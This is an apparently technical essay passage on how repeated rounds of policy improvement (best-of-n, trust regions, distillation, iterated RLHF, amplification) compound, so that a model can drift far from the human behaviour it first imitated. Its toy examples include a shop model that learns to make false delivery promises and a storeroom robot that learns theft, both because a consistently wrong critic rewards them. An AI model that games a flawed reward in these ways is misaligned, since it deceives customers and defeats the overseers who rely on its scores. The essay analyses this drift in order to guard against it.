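The KL figures come from the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show that it exceeds the true KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at $n=1{,}024$ is at most about 0.002 nats. They also show that best-of-n beats the model it draws from in at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons. Each model in the tournament therefore wins at most two thirds of its comparisons with its predecessor, but the tenth can win 99.9% of its comparisons with the first.

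Best-of-n sampling weights each answer by $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the original model's answers that it beats. This is a tilt of size $n-1$ with $\log u$ as the score. One, two and three rounds of best-of-2 amount to tilts of size 1, 3 and 7, so each round adds twice as much strength as the one before. The growth is this fast because each round re-ranks answers against a stronger set, even though the critic's scores stay fixed.

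Quantilizers compound in the same way. Keeping the top tenth of a top tenth leaves the top hundredth of the original. After $K$ rounds with the same scores, the result is a single quantilizer with fraction $q^K$, and the harm bound rises from $1/q$ to $1/q^K$. Carey's limit on hidden loss weakens from $k/q$ to $k/q^2$ in the second round, because the first quantilizer now supplies the demonstrations.

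The shop reaches this limit with the second 0.1-quantilizer, which makes the false promise every time. This costs a hundred times as much per message as the staff's occasional false promises. A milder rule, which discards only the worst tenth of replies each round, reaches the same point after 44 rounds.

### Why successive KL figures mislead

In both tables, the sum of the KL divergences between successive rounds is far below the KL divergence from the start. For the storeroom, the five steps sum to 0.71 nats, against a total of 4.52. An exact identity accounts for the difference:

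$$D(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_0)=D(\pi_k\|\pi_0)+D(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)+\sum_a\big(\pi_{k+1}(a)-\pi_k(a)\big)\log\frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence. The last term is positive when a round further raises the probability of options that earlier rounds favoured. A loop with a consistent critic does this in every round. In the third round of the storeroom example, the total rises by 0.92 nats, of which the step's own KL contributes 0.20 and the last term 0.71 (the parts don't quite sum because of rounding).

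*Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) bounds this term by the largest log density ratio so far, multiplied by the square root of twice the step's KL divergence. Because of the square root, a small KL divergence limits the term less than its size suggests. For a step of 0.0001 nats, the square root is about 0.014, more than a hundred times the divergence.

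KL divergence between nearby policies behaves like a squared distance. If someone walks ten metres in one-metre strides, the squared stride lengths sum to 10, but the square of the whole distance is 100. A small tilt of size $h$ has a KL divergence of about $h^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)/2$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the scores. Since $K$ such tilts amount to one of size $Kh$, the divergence between the first and last policies is about $K$ times the sum of the per-step divergences, as long as it stays small. Dividing the same overall change into finer steps therefore reduces the sum without changing the final policy.

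The best-of-2 tournament shows the same thing. After many rounds, nearly all of the model's answers are ones whose probability doubled in almost every round, so each extra round adds close to $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the total KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL divergence from the previous round is only 0.19 nats, because it averages over all of the current round's answers, and many of those gained much less in that round.

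Maximum log density ratios do add up to a valid bound. For any single option, the log ratio between the last policy and the first is the sum of its log ratios over the rounds, and each of those is at most that round's maximum:

$$\max_a\log\frac{\pi_K(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;\le\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max_a\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a)}{\pi_k(a)}$$

This holds for any critic, frozen or re-evaluated. If a developer caps every round's density ratio at $c$, the total ratio after $K$ rounds is at most $c^K$. But for any $c$ above 1, this bound grows without limit as $K$ increases. With a cap of 1.01, an option can become at most 1% more likely per round, but the bound after a thousand rounds allows a factor of about 21,000.

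### Iterative BOND

*BOND* (Google DeepMind, 2024) turns the multiplication of $n$ into a training method, aiming for the benefits of a large $n$ without choosing one in advance. It gives three reasons for caution about large values: the model eventually exploits flaws in the critic, small errors in estimating an answer's rank grow when the estimate is raised to the power $n-1$, and sampling takes too much compute. Its iterative version fixes $n$ at a small number and distils the best-of-n distribution of a "moving anchor". The researchers periodically replace this anchor, a copy of the model, with the latest version, so the method is re-centring despite the name.

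They tested it on XSum, a summarization task, with a critic that judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Some runs aimed at a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the starting model. The others used $n=2$ or $n=4$ and moved the anchor every 1,000 training steps. With perfect distillation, the $n=2$ run would reach the best-of-16 target in its fourth period and the $n=4$ run in its second, and both would then pass it.

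The fixed runs levelled off, sooner with smaller $n$. The iterative runs kept improving throughout, faster with $n=4$ than with $n=2$. Both kinds of run followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL divergence from the starting model. Re-centring therefore let the iterative runs improve past the point where the fixed runs had stopped, without requiring more divergence for the same improvement.

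The team then trained Gemma, Google's family of open models, with a version that needs less compute, in which the anchor trails the model as a moving average. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, using four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Stronger penalties kept both reward and divergence lower. With the iterative method, reward kept rising and KL divergence from the starting model grew linearly. The tournament arithmetic predicts this linear growth, at about $\log 2$ per round when distillation is exact.

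The team considers it an advantage that nobody has to commit to a penalty strength. Without that commitment, though, the length of the training run determines how far the model moves. A trailing anchor or an extra penalty for leaving the anchor could slow the drift, but neither would limit how far it eventually goes. The trailing anchor reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence than an anchor that jumped every 50 steps. Moving away from the starting model does not prove harm. Google used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat a comparable Mistral model on both safety and following instructions.

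*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n converges to a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, provided that $n$ is at least 2 and the starting model gives every answer some probability. When a fixed score decides the comparisons, such a policy gives only top-scoring answers, so it is a maximizer.

Imperfect distillation can slow the accumulation. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), a model distilled from an improved version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, averaged 71.1 on competition mathematics, against 73.8 for the version it copied, with a quarter of the KL divergence from the base model. Because both divergences were measured from the base model, these figures are a safer guide than figures that measure each step from the one before.

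### What conservative steps protect

Reinforcement learning has a long tradition of methods, backed by proofs, that limit each step. The limits in "conservative" and "trust region" methods address error in the critic. They don't limit the total change, though a reader could easily take the names to mean that they do.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, start from the danger of taking a greedy step with approximate values. If the largest error in any state is $\varepsilon$, the step can lower performance by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times the error when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. Their remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, replaces only a share $\alpha$ of the current policy $\pi$ with the improved one, $\pi'$:

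$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'$$

The developer estimates the *policy advantage* $\mathbb{A}$, which is how much better the actions of $\pi'$ are than those of $\pi$, on average, in the states $\pi$ visits. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, where $\pi'$ may choose badly. A small $\alpha$ keeps the visited states nearly the same, so the estimate is still a good guide. Kakade and Langford prove that a suitable $\alpha$ raises performance by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward.

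Because performance can't exceed $R$, these gains must run out. The algorithm stops when the estimated advantage is too small to rely on, which takes at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error of the procedure that looks for better policies. With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 7,200 rounds. The stopping rule depends on how much improvement remains, not on the distance from the first policy.

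Replacements also compound. If each round replaces 10% of the policy, the original human policy keeps a weight of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, after 50 rounds. At 1% per round, the weight still falls that far, but it takes about 530 rounds. The remaining weight also doesn't protect against new behaviour. If the new policy $\pi'$ always picks an action that people take once in a million times, a single 10% replacement makes that action 100,000 times likelier.

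Mixtures are awkward to maintain with neural networks, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to any new policy close enough to the old one. The method estimates the new policy's performance using the states that the old policy visits, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. This gives a lower bound on the new policy's true performance. Maximizing this bound in every round produces a sequence of policies whose true performance never falls.

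The penalty in the theorem would make the steps tiny, so the practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence from the old policy to a chosen $\delta$. The set of policies within that limit is the *trust region*. After each update, the developer draws a new region around the new policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a bound on how much performance one such update can lose, again relative to the policy just before it.

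Current work on language models uses the same construction. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the average KL divergence between the new model and the previous one, and notes that the guarantee holds whichever of the two policies comes first in the formula. Even the guarantee for a single step is less secure in large systems than in the theorems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that when a function approximator such as a neural network estimates the values, its errors can make policy iteration oscillate or diverge. It adds that conservative policy iteration has lacked a version that keeps its guarantee in that setting.

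When the critic is accurate, the guarantee of steady improvement helps move the loop towards the critic's optimum. Suppose the furniture shop allows each round a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the previous round, and each round shifts as much probability to the false promise as that limit permits, keeping the other replies in the same proportions to one another. The promise goes from 1% of replies to 50% in ten rounds and passes 99% in twenty. The divergences between successive rounds add up to 0.2 nats over the twenty rounds, while the final KL divergence from the staff is about 4.6 nats.

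Starting from a much rarer reply hardly changes the number of rounds needed. A reply that the staff would give once in a trillion messages could reach 50% in about thirteen rounds under the same limit. In practice, a model would be unlikely to sample such a reply and so would have no chance to learn it, but the trust region does not cause that problem.

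## When the loop misses the optimum or has a different end point

Howard's proof assumes an exact critic, and the compounding arithmetic assumes a faithful copy after every round. In practice, developers' critics score some actions wrongly, their copies lose part of each improvement, and after enough rounds a model's answers can become too similar for selection to improve them. Some developers also retrain the critic on new human judgments between rounds, and one well-known proposal uses no outside reward. All of this can change where the loop ends, but it does much less to keep the model close to the people it first imitated.

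### Errors in the critic

Suppose the critic's value estimates are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state. The loop may then never settle on a single policy, but *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard bound on how far its policies can fall short of the optimum in the long run:

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount of 0.99, this bound is 19,800 times the critic's error, a hundred times the limit for a single greedy step, because the losses from successive rounds can add up. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the best possible total is 100, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 198, which is more than any policy could lose. To guarantee a total within 1 of the optimum, the developer would have to keep the error below about 0.00005.

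No better bound holds in general. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, describe a chain of numbered states in which the loss reaches this bound. In every state but the first, the system can move one state down without penalty or stay and incur one, so moving is always best. The loop starts from the optimal policy. In round $k$, the critic underrates state $k$ by $\varepsilon$ and overrates state $k+1$ by $\varepsilon$, just enough to make staying in state $k+1$ look as good as moving. Each round can shift the mistake one state up, where the penalty is larger. With a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss in the worst state is 0.18 after one round, 1.17 after ten, and 1.8 in the limit.

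According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, experiments suggest that the bound is often too pessimistic and that most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. If the policies converge, the bound drops to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same as for a single greedy step.

These bounds measure lost reward, though, and a policy can lose a lot of reward without resembling a human one. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) gives a version for a finite number of rounds, where the starting policy's shortfall has weight $\gamma^t$ after $t$ rounds. With a discount of 0.99, that weight is below 1% after 500 rounds, so the human starting point matters equally little whether the critic is poor or perfect.

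Gentle steps make the loop less sensitive to some errors, because tilts add up and errors that vary at random partly cancel. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) prove this for value iteration with a KL penalty on each step. Errors average out instead of accumulating, and the loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of its square. Some of their assumptions fail for neural networks. For example, successive critics often learn from overlapping data, so their errors are similar. *StaQ* (2025) tested the averaging in simple environments with a neural network critic, and the averaged error did fall below the latest critic's error as rounds went on.

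Suppose one reply is better than another by 0.1 points, and in each round the critic misjudges the difference by a random amount, typically about 1 point. A greedy choice based on one round's scores picks the worse reply 46% of the time. Over 400 rounds, the true differences add up to 40 points and the random errors to only about 20, so the worse reply has the higher total score about 2% of the time. If the critic instead overrates the worse reply by 0.2 points in every round, the errors accumulate without cancelling. After 400 rounds, the worse reply's total score is 40 points higher, and tilts of size 0.1 have multiplied its probability relative to the better reply's by about 55.

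Small steps therefore filter out accidental errors but keep systematic ones, such as the mistake that the critics in the shop and the storeroom make in every round.

### When all the samples score alike

A loop stalls when its answers lose their variety and all score the same. Language model developers often run into this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, then raises or lowers the probability of each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. When all the answers are right, every score equals the average, so the scores produce no update.

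Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two small Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the models had already solved in all eight of eight attempts. GRPO raised the smaller model's average over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 and the larger one's from 35.8 to 38.7. When each model also wrote two deliberately wrong solutions for every group of eight, giving GRPO failures to compare with the correct solutions, the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2. Adding zero scores to the group without writing any wrong solutions gave mixed results, and the larger model did worse than with plain GRPO.

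A loop that stops for this reason has reached the critic's optimum on those problems, since every answer gets the top score. In the furniture shop, nearly all samples score alike after ten rounds of best-of-2, because nearly all of them are false promises.

Diversity can also disappear before the loop reaches the optimum. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) analyses models that learn only from a finite sample of their predecessor's output, with no selection. Each round with a sample of size $N$ removes, on average, $1/N$ of the remaining diversity, measured as the chance that two draws differ. With 1,000 examples per round, half the diversity is gone after about 700 rounds. If this continues, the model ends up always giving the same answer, which is determined by chance.

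Finite samples can protect people from rare harms. The guards take the goods in 0.5% of cases. If the developer draws 200 episodes and reweights them, there is a 37% chance that none includes theft, so the first round has no theft to reinforce. With 2,000 episodes, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. This protection is accidental, and it weakens as developers use more data, which they otherwise have good reason to do.

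Loss of variety can also reverse progress. *R-Zero* is a self-play loop for language models that generates its own training problems. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that *R-Zero*'s mathematics score on a 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A variant that penalizes recycled problems and repeated skills kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related decline in reinforcement learning, in which a model settles on a few solutions per problem and becomes less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

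A model doesn't move back towards human behaviour just because its benchmark score falls. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that traces the plateau of long self-play runs to a problem generator that learned to exploit flaws in its reward. In such a case, progress on the intended task stops because the loop is now improving something else that scores well.

### Does a better teacher make a better student?

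The second premise of the policy iteration argument is that distillation preserves the improvement. Research on *self-distillation* has cast doubt on this. In self-distillation, the teacher is a model given helpful feedback, such as an error log or a correct solution. The student is the same model without the feedback, and the developer trains it to match the teacher's probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's average reward. Some methods minimize the *reverse KL*, which averages the log ratio of student to teacher probabilities over the student's own answers. This strongly pushes the student to drop answers the teacher rarely gives, even fairly good ones. The proof uses three possible answers. In the numerical illustration that follows,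 both updates start from the student and use a step size of 0.1.

| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1% | 50% | 49% | 0.26 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| After a reverse-KL step | 1.8% | 40.1% | 58.1% | 0.22 |
| After a cross-entropy step | 5.9% | 45.1% | 49% | 0.28 |

The reverse-KL step moves probability away from mediocre answers, mostly to bad ones. *Forward cross-entropy*, which Agrawal and colleagues recommend, averages over the teacher's answers instead. To a first approximation, it moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher, so the reward rises by the step size times the gap between their rewards. The proof assumes that the set of situations is fixed and that the student can represent a small move towards the teacher.

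This failure hardly touches the loops in the shop and the storeroom. To first order, a reverse-KL step changes the average reward by the step size times

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(r,\ \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. If the teacher is a tilt of the student, its log ratio is the score times the tilt's size plus a constant, and the covariance is that size times the variance of the scores. It is positive whenever scores differ. Best-of-n sampling also favours higher scores over lower ones throughout, so its covariance can't be negative either. In the table, the teacher gives mediocre answers far less often than the student but bad ones just as often, and no selection by score would do that. The danger comes from teachers that improve through hints.

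Distillation can also fail when a model learns one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some methods compare the student with the teacher at each token but don't count a choice's later effects when judging it. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which such a method gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while a method that counts those effects reaches 2/5.

Training often works without the guarantee. On four sets of science questions, a reverse-KL method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 47.5% to 73.0% in five hours, while the cross-entropy method reached 76.1%. The reverse-KL run was less steady, and its best-of-16 results on biology fell sharply after about 100 steps. The model still changed a great deal, so a developer could not have relied on the missing guarantee to keep it near its starting point.

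*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* describes a loop that stopped improving and then resumed. Over six rounds, the average score of a small Qwen3 model on three mathematics competitions rose from 67.9 to 80.6. In the fourth round, distilling from a newly trained teacher no longer helped. The team then used the difference between that teacher and a weaker, earlier model as the training signal, and the score rose from 76.4 to 79.3. When they skipped distillation and kept training the teacher, one run gained 0.2 points in its second round and another lost 2.2.

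At the stall, the model's KL divergence from the base model averaged 0.037 nats per token. These models write long answers, and over 10,000 tokens that adds up to roughly 370 nats. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,024 answers produces a divergence of at most 5.93 nats. The reward in this case was for a correct final answer, so the distance is no sign of harm, but a developer can't infer from a stall that a model has stayed close to the base model.

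### When the critic learns from new judgments

The third premise requires the same reward in every round. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect new human judgments of the latest model's outputs and retrain the critic on them. An answer that scored best in one round may score badly in the next, so the loop may have no single optimum to approach.

If such a loop has an end point, it is a policy that scores highest under a critic trained on people's judgments of that policy's own outputs. Such a policy may not exist. Suppose the furniture shop's judges now check the next day whether the sofa arrived, and the shop trains each critic only on the latest batch of replies. Once the model makes many false promises, the judges mark them down and the model stops making them. The next batch contains no false promises, so the next critic has no evidence against them.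 If that critic scores them highly because they resemble other reassuring replies, the model starts making them again.

The shop can break this cycle by keeping all the old judgments. But if the judges' standards also stay the same, the loop again has a fixed optimum. The judges' verdict is now the reward, each new critic estimates it better, and the loop ends at whatever the judges rate highest after seeing it. Fresh judgments correct the critic's errors on outputs that nobody had yet judged, but not the judges' own consistent mistakes. If the judges still rate replies after one minute, the false promise will get the highest rating no matter how many new ratings the shop collects.

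Small steps help here by giving judges time to notice a problem before it becomes common. Suppose the judges review 100 of the robot's episodes per round, under the whole-episode tilts of size 0.1. After the first round, the robot takes the goods in 2.3% of episodes, so the judges have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. If they recognize it as theft, they can correct the critic while the theft is still rare.

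The developer is less likely to catch the behaviour in time when it starts out rarer and reviews are less frequent. Suppose the guards take the goods once in a million episodes, and the developer collects judgments only every fifth round. At round five the robot takes the goods in about 0.2% of episodes, so a sample of 100 has about a four in five chance of including none of them. By the next review, at round ten, the robot takes the goods in more than three quarters of episodes. The critic has then scored this behaviour as recovered property for ten rounds before any judge is likely to have seen it.

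Judges also need to understand the answers they judge. An answer can score well because it is good or because its faults are hard for the people checking it to notice, and every round of selection favours both qualities. The problem is worse when a model judges its own outputs. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models then tend to select answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs, which can amplify false claims. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* concludes more generally that what matters for such a loop is how much corrective information it still receives from outside.

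### Improvement by thinking longer

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a loop without an outside reward. The post is about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go without data from human games and, like MuZero, learns to reproduce the results of its own tree search. One function predicts which move the search will choose, another predicts who will win, and both guide the 1,600 steps of the next search. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which provides a better training target.

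*Iterated distillation and amplification* replaces the tree search with other ways of thinking harder. The first model imitates a person. An *amplification* step then calls the model many times to reach a better judgment than one call could give, for instance by splitting a question into parts and answering each separately. Distillation follows, and the process repeats. In one version, a person works with two copies of the latest model. If the first model matches one person, the second imitates a team of three, the third a team of seven, and the model after ten rounds a team of 2,047.

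Christiano's argument concerns where such a loop ends. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead starts from an improvement operator, in this case tree search, and converges towards a fixed point of that operator:

$$\pi^{*}=\mathcal{I}\,\pi^{*}$$

At the fixed point, applying the improvement operator again changes nothing. This point is Howard's optimum if the operator is a greedy step under a fixed reward, or a policy whose answers no longer change on reflection if the operator is "think longer". Christiano argues that if the operator preserves alignment (roughly, trying to do what people want), the loop can produce very powerful systems that are still aligned. He doesn't think tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would preserve alignment. Thinking longer might,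 if the starting policy is close enough to being aligned.

Suppose people who answer at a glance say that 17 times 24 is 408 only 1% of the time. Anyone who works it out gets 408, and a distilled model would soon give that answer every time. The answer's density ratio would then be 100, as large as that of the false promise under a maximizer, but the change is harmless. Christiano's loop may depart from quick human answers without limit, so its safety must come from the operator rather than from staying close to the original policy.

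The first objection concerns distillation. One commenter under the post calls making this step safe the hardest challenge of the approach, since an arbitrary round of supervised learning need not be safe. Replies suggest adversarial training, verification and transparency as possible remedies. The commenter doubts that systems restricted in this way could compete with unrestricted ones, and gives only a 30% chance that an aligned system would take at most ten times as long to build. Christiano was more hopeful in a 2017 statement quoted in the same thread, giving perhaps as much as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents.

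Another objection is that Go provides a check that most questions lack. Somebody wins even if both players move at random, so the value function always has true results to learn from. A model that only predicts its own further deliberation has no such results. Someone replying in the thread accepts that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable.

Small faults may also compound, depending on the amplification step. Suppose each distillation introduces a fault into 1% of the model's answers. If the next amplification repairs half of all faults, the share of faulty answers never exceeds 2%. If it repairs none, the share grows by about a percentage point per round. If faults in some answers cause faults in others, so that amplification multiplies the share by 1.2, half of all answers are faulty after 14 rounds.

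Using many copies of a model doesn't guarantee that mistakes get corrected. If three assistants each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. But three copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and then voting doesn't correct it. Deliberation also needs a standard for preferring one conclusion to another, and a consistent bias in that standard has the same effect as the same bias in a critic.

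### What unbounded change requires

The loop reaches the exact optimum only if nearly all of the argument's assumptions hold. The critic must estimate one fixed reward accurately, distillation must not cancel the gains, the model must keep trying enough different actions to find the best one, and the loop must run until no improvement remains.

Moving far from the original human policy requires much less than reaching the optimum. Each round must start from the latest policy, distillation must keep some fixed share of the change, and the rounds must continue without their steps shrinking too fast. In the storeroom example, if distillation keeps only a tenth of each tilt, the robot needs 50 rounds instead of five to take the goods in 91% of cases. The critic must also favour some actions consistently, but it doesn't have to be accurate.

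The consistency of the critic's scores mainly affects how fast the policy changes. If a critic scores one reply 1 point above another in every round, a hundred tilts of size 0.1 multiply the odds of the first reply over the second by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the difference in scores is random each round, with a typical size of 1 point, a change that large typically takes 10,000 rounds, because random steps add up only with the square root of their number. Even a critic that scores at random will eventually move a re-centred loop far from the human policy it started with, in an unpredictable direction.

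## Limiting the rounds or shrinking the steps

A developer who wants to improve on human behaviour without drifting ever further from it can stop after a few rounds or make each step smaller than the last. Both methods limit the sum of the step sizes. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) calls this sum the *total horizon* and uses it to compare one large step with several small ones. If round $k$ applies a tilt of size $h_k$, the total horizon after $K$ rounds is $T=h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_K$.

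Suppose the critic's highest and lowest scores in a round never differ by more than $B$. A tilt of size $h$ then multiplies no option's probability by more than $e^{hB}$. These factors multiply from round to round, so

$$\frac{\pi_K(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;\le\;e^{B(h_1+\cdots+h_K)}=e^{BT}$$

With scores from 0 to 1, step sizes that total 2.3 keep every density ratio at or below ten, whether that total is used in one round or divided among a thousand. This holds whether the critic is frozen or re-evaluated.

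However, action values can span a large range, from 0 to 100 if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99. A total of 2.3 then allows a factor of $e^{230}$. The bound also covers only a single action. The probability of an episode of $m$ moves can change by the product of $m$ such factors, so a critic that scores each word of an answer separately needs far smaller steps than one that scores the whole answer.

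### The case for a single round

In the first round, the critic evaluates only what people actually do, which the developer has records of. From the second round on, the critic must evaluate a policy that may never have acted in the world. Researchers study this problem as *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested whether one round is enough. They trained a model to imitate the recorded behaviour, estimated that behaviour's action values, and improved the policy once, trying three rules for the improvement. The first drew several actions from the imitation model and took the one with the highest value, the second maximized value minus a KL penalty, and the third imitated the records with more weight on high-value actions.

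The comparison covered 16 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark built mostly on simulated robots. On ten of them, the best one-round result beat the best result an earlier study had reported for methods that improve the policy repeatedly. It tied on one and lost on five, three of which came from robots that moved at random.

A second comparison used the same code and the same kind of penalty for all three methods. With records of middling quality from a hopping robot, one round scored 83.3, several full rounds scored 53.0, and continual small updates scored 54.2, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. With records of random movement from a running robot, one round did worst, scoring 6.9, compared with 13.7 for several full rounds and 16.3 for continual small updates.

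In all these versions, the penalty held the policy near the recorded behaviour, so unlimited drift can't explain why extra rounds did worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the failure to the critic, for two reasons. As the policy changes, fewer of the records resemble what it now does, so the estimates of its value become noisier. The loop also exploits the critic's mistakes. If the records produce the same error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ whichever policy the critic evaluates, the estimate is

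$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The critic's errors act as a second reward. They are small where there are many records, so they barely affect the values of the original behaviour. Each further round moves the policy towards places where the critic overestimates, which tend to have few records.

In a small grid world, one square gave a reward of 1, and the many bad squares gave −0.5 on average, with a lot of random variation. After 10,000 recorded moves, a few bad squares looked good by luck. Later rounds of improvement moved the policy towards those squares, and the policy from the first round had the highest true value.

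The team also checked the running robot with a second critic, trained from scratch on separate records. Its errors also grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, but it did not share the first critic's tendency to overestimate. Fresh data would therefore remove the overestimation but not the growth in errors.

### What a single round misses

The storeroom plan took two greedy rounds to find, and a useful plan with many moves can take many. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a lower bound on how much $k$ rounds of tilting gain over one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

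$$J(\pi_k)-J(\pi_1)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{1}{H\eta}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z_t\big]-\sqrt{\frac{C^*H}{N}}$$

Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $N$ is the number of records. $C^*$ is larger when the records cover the best policy's behaviour less well. The constant $Z_t$ rescales the probabilities in round $t$, and its logarithm is large when the current policy still has much better actions available. If that logarithm stays about the same on average, the first term depends on $k/H$, so a task ten times as long needs ten times as many rounds for the same guaranteed gain.

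The theorem assumes that the records cover the states the best policy visits, and that the policy can store separate probabilities for every state. It proves that many rounds are enough for a gain, but not that fewer would fail. Several rounds beat one in grid worlds with noisy data. On seven Atari games, with episodes of up to 27,000 moves, a one-round method did much worse than CQL, which improves repeatedly and deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. The Atari methods differ in both their critics and their number of rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

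These results are consistent with those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Extra rounds help most when the starting behaviour is poor and the records cover many alternatives, which is why they did better on random data. Records of competent people usually show good behaviour and cover few alternatives, so a developer who starts from them has more reason to stop at one round.

Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that a fixed set of records can support further rounds. They prove a lower bound on each round's true gain, which equals the estimated gain minus a penalty. In slightly simplified form, the penalty is

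$$4\gamma A\,\delta\,\big(\delta+D+\tfrac{m}{2}\big)$$

$A$ is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action, $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the round moves in any state, and $m$ measures how badly the imitation model fits the records. $D$ is the average share of probability that earlier rounds have already moved. Zhuang and colleagues treat $D$ as a constant because the next step can't change it, but it grows as the loop continues, which makes the same small step harder to justify later. Ignoring $m$, the penalty for a step that moves 1% of the probability is 51 times as large when earlier rounds have already moved half the probability as when the policy still matches the imitation model.

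Choi and colleagues held the total fixed and varied the number of steps on nine simulated-robot tasks. For totals up to 1.5, scores averaged 66.6 with one step and 69.1 with four. For totals between 1.5 and 10, the averages were 41.9 and 79.9, and for totals between 10 and 40 they were 19.3 and 41.4. Splitting the total extended the range of totals that worked, but every version did badly once the total was large enough.

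This supports limiting the total, though the total is only a rough measure of how far a policy moves. The four-step version also trained its critic on the actions of its first, smaller step, so the two versions had different critics. Its final policy was farther from the recorded actions, even though it scored higher.

### Where the true score peaks

A developer who runs several rounds wants to stop when the true score is highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that happens. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller critics, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized language models against those critics.

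The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the critic's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the critic's flaws make it fall. Both constants depend on the method and the critic, and larger critics had smaller $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

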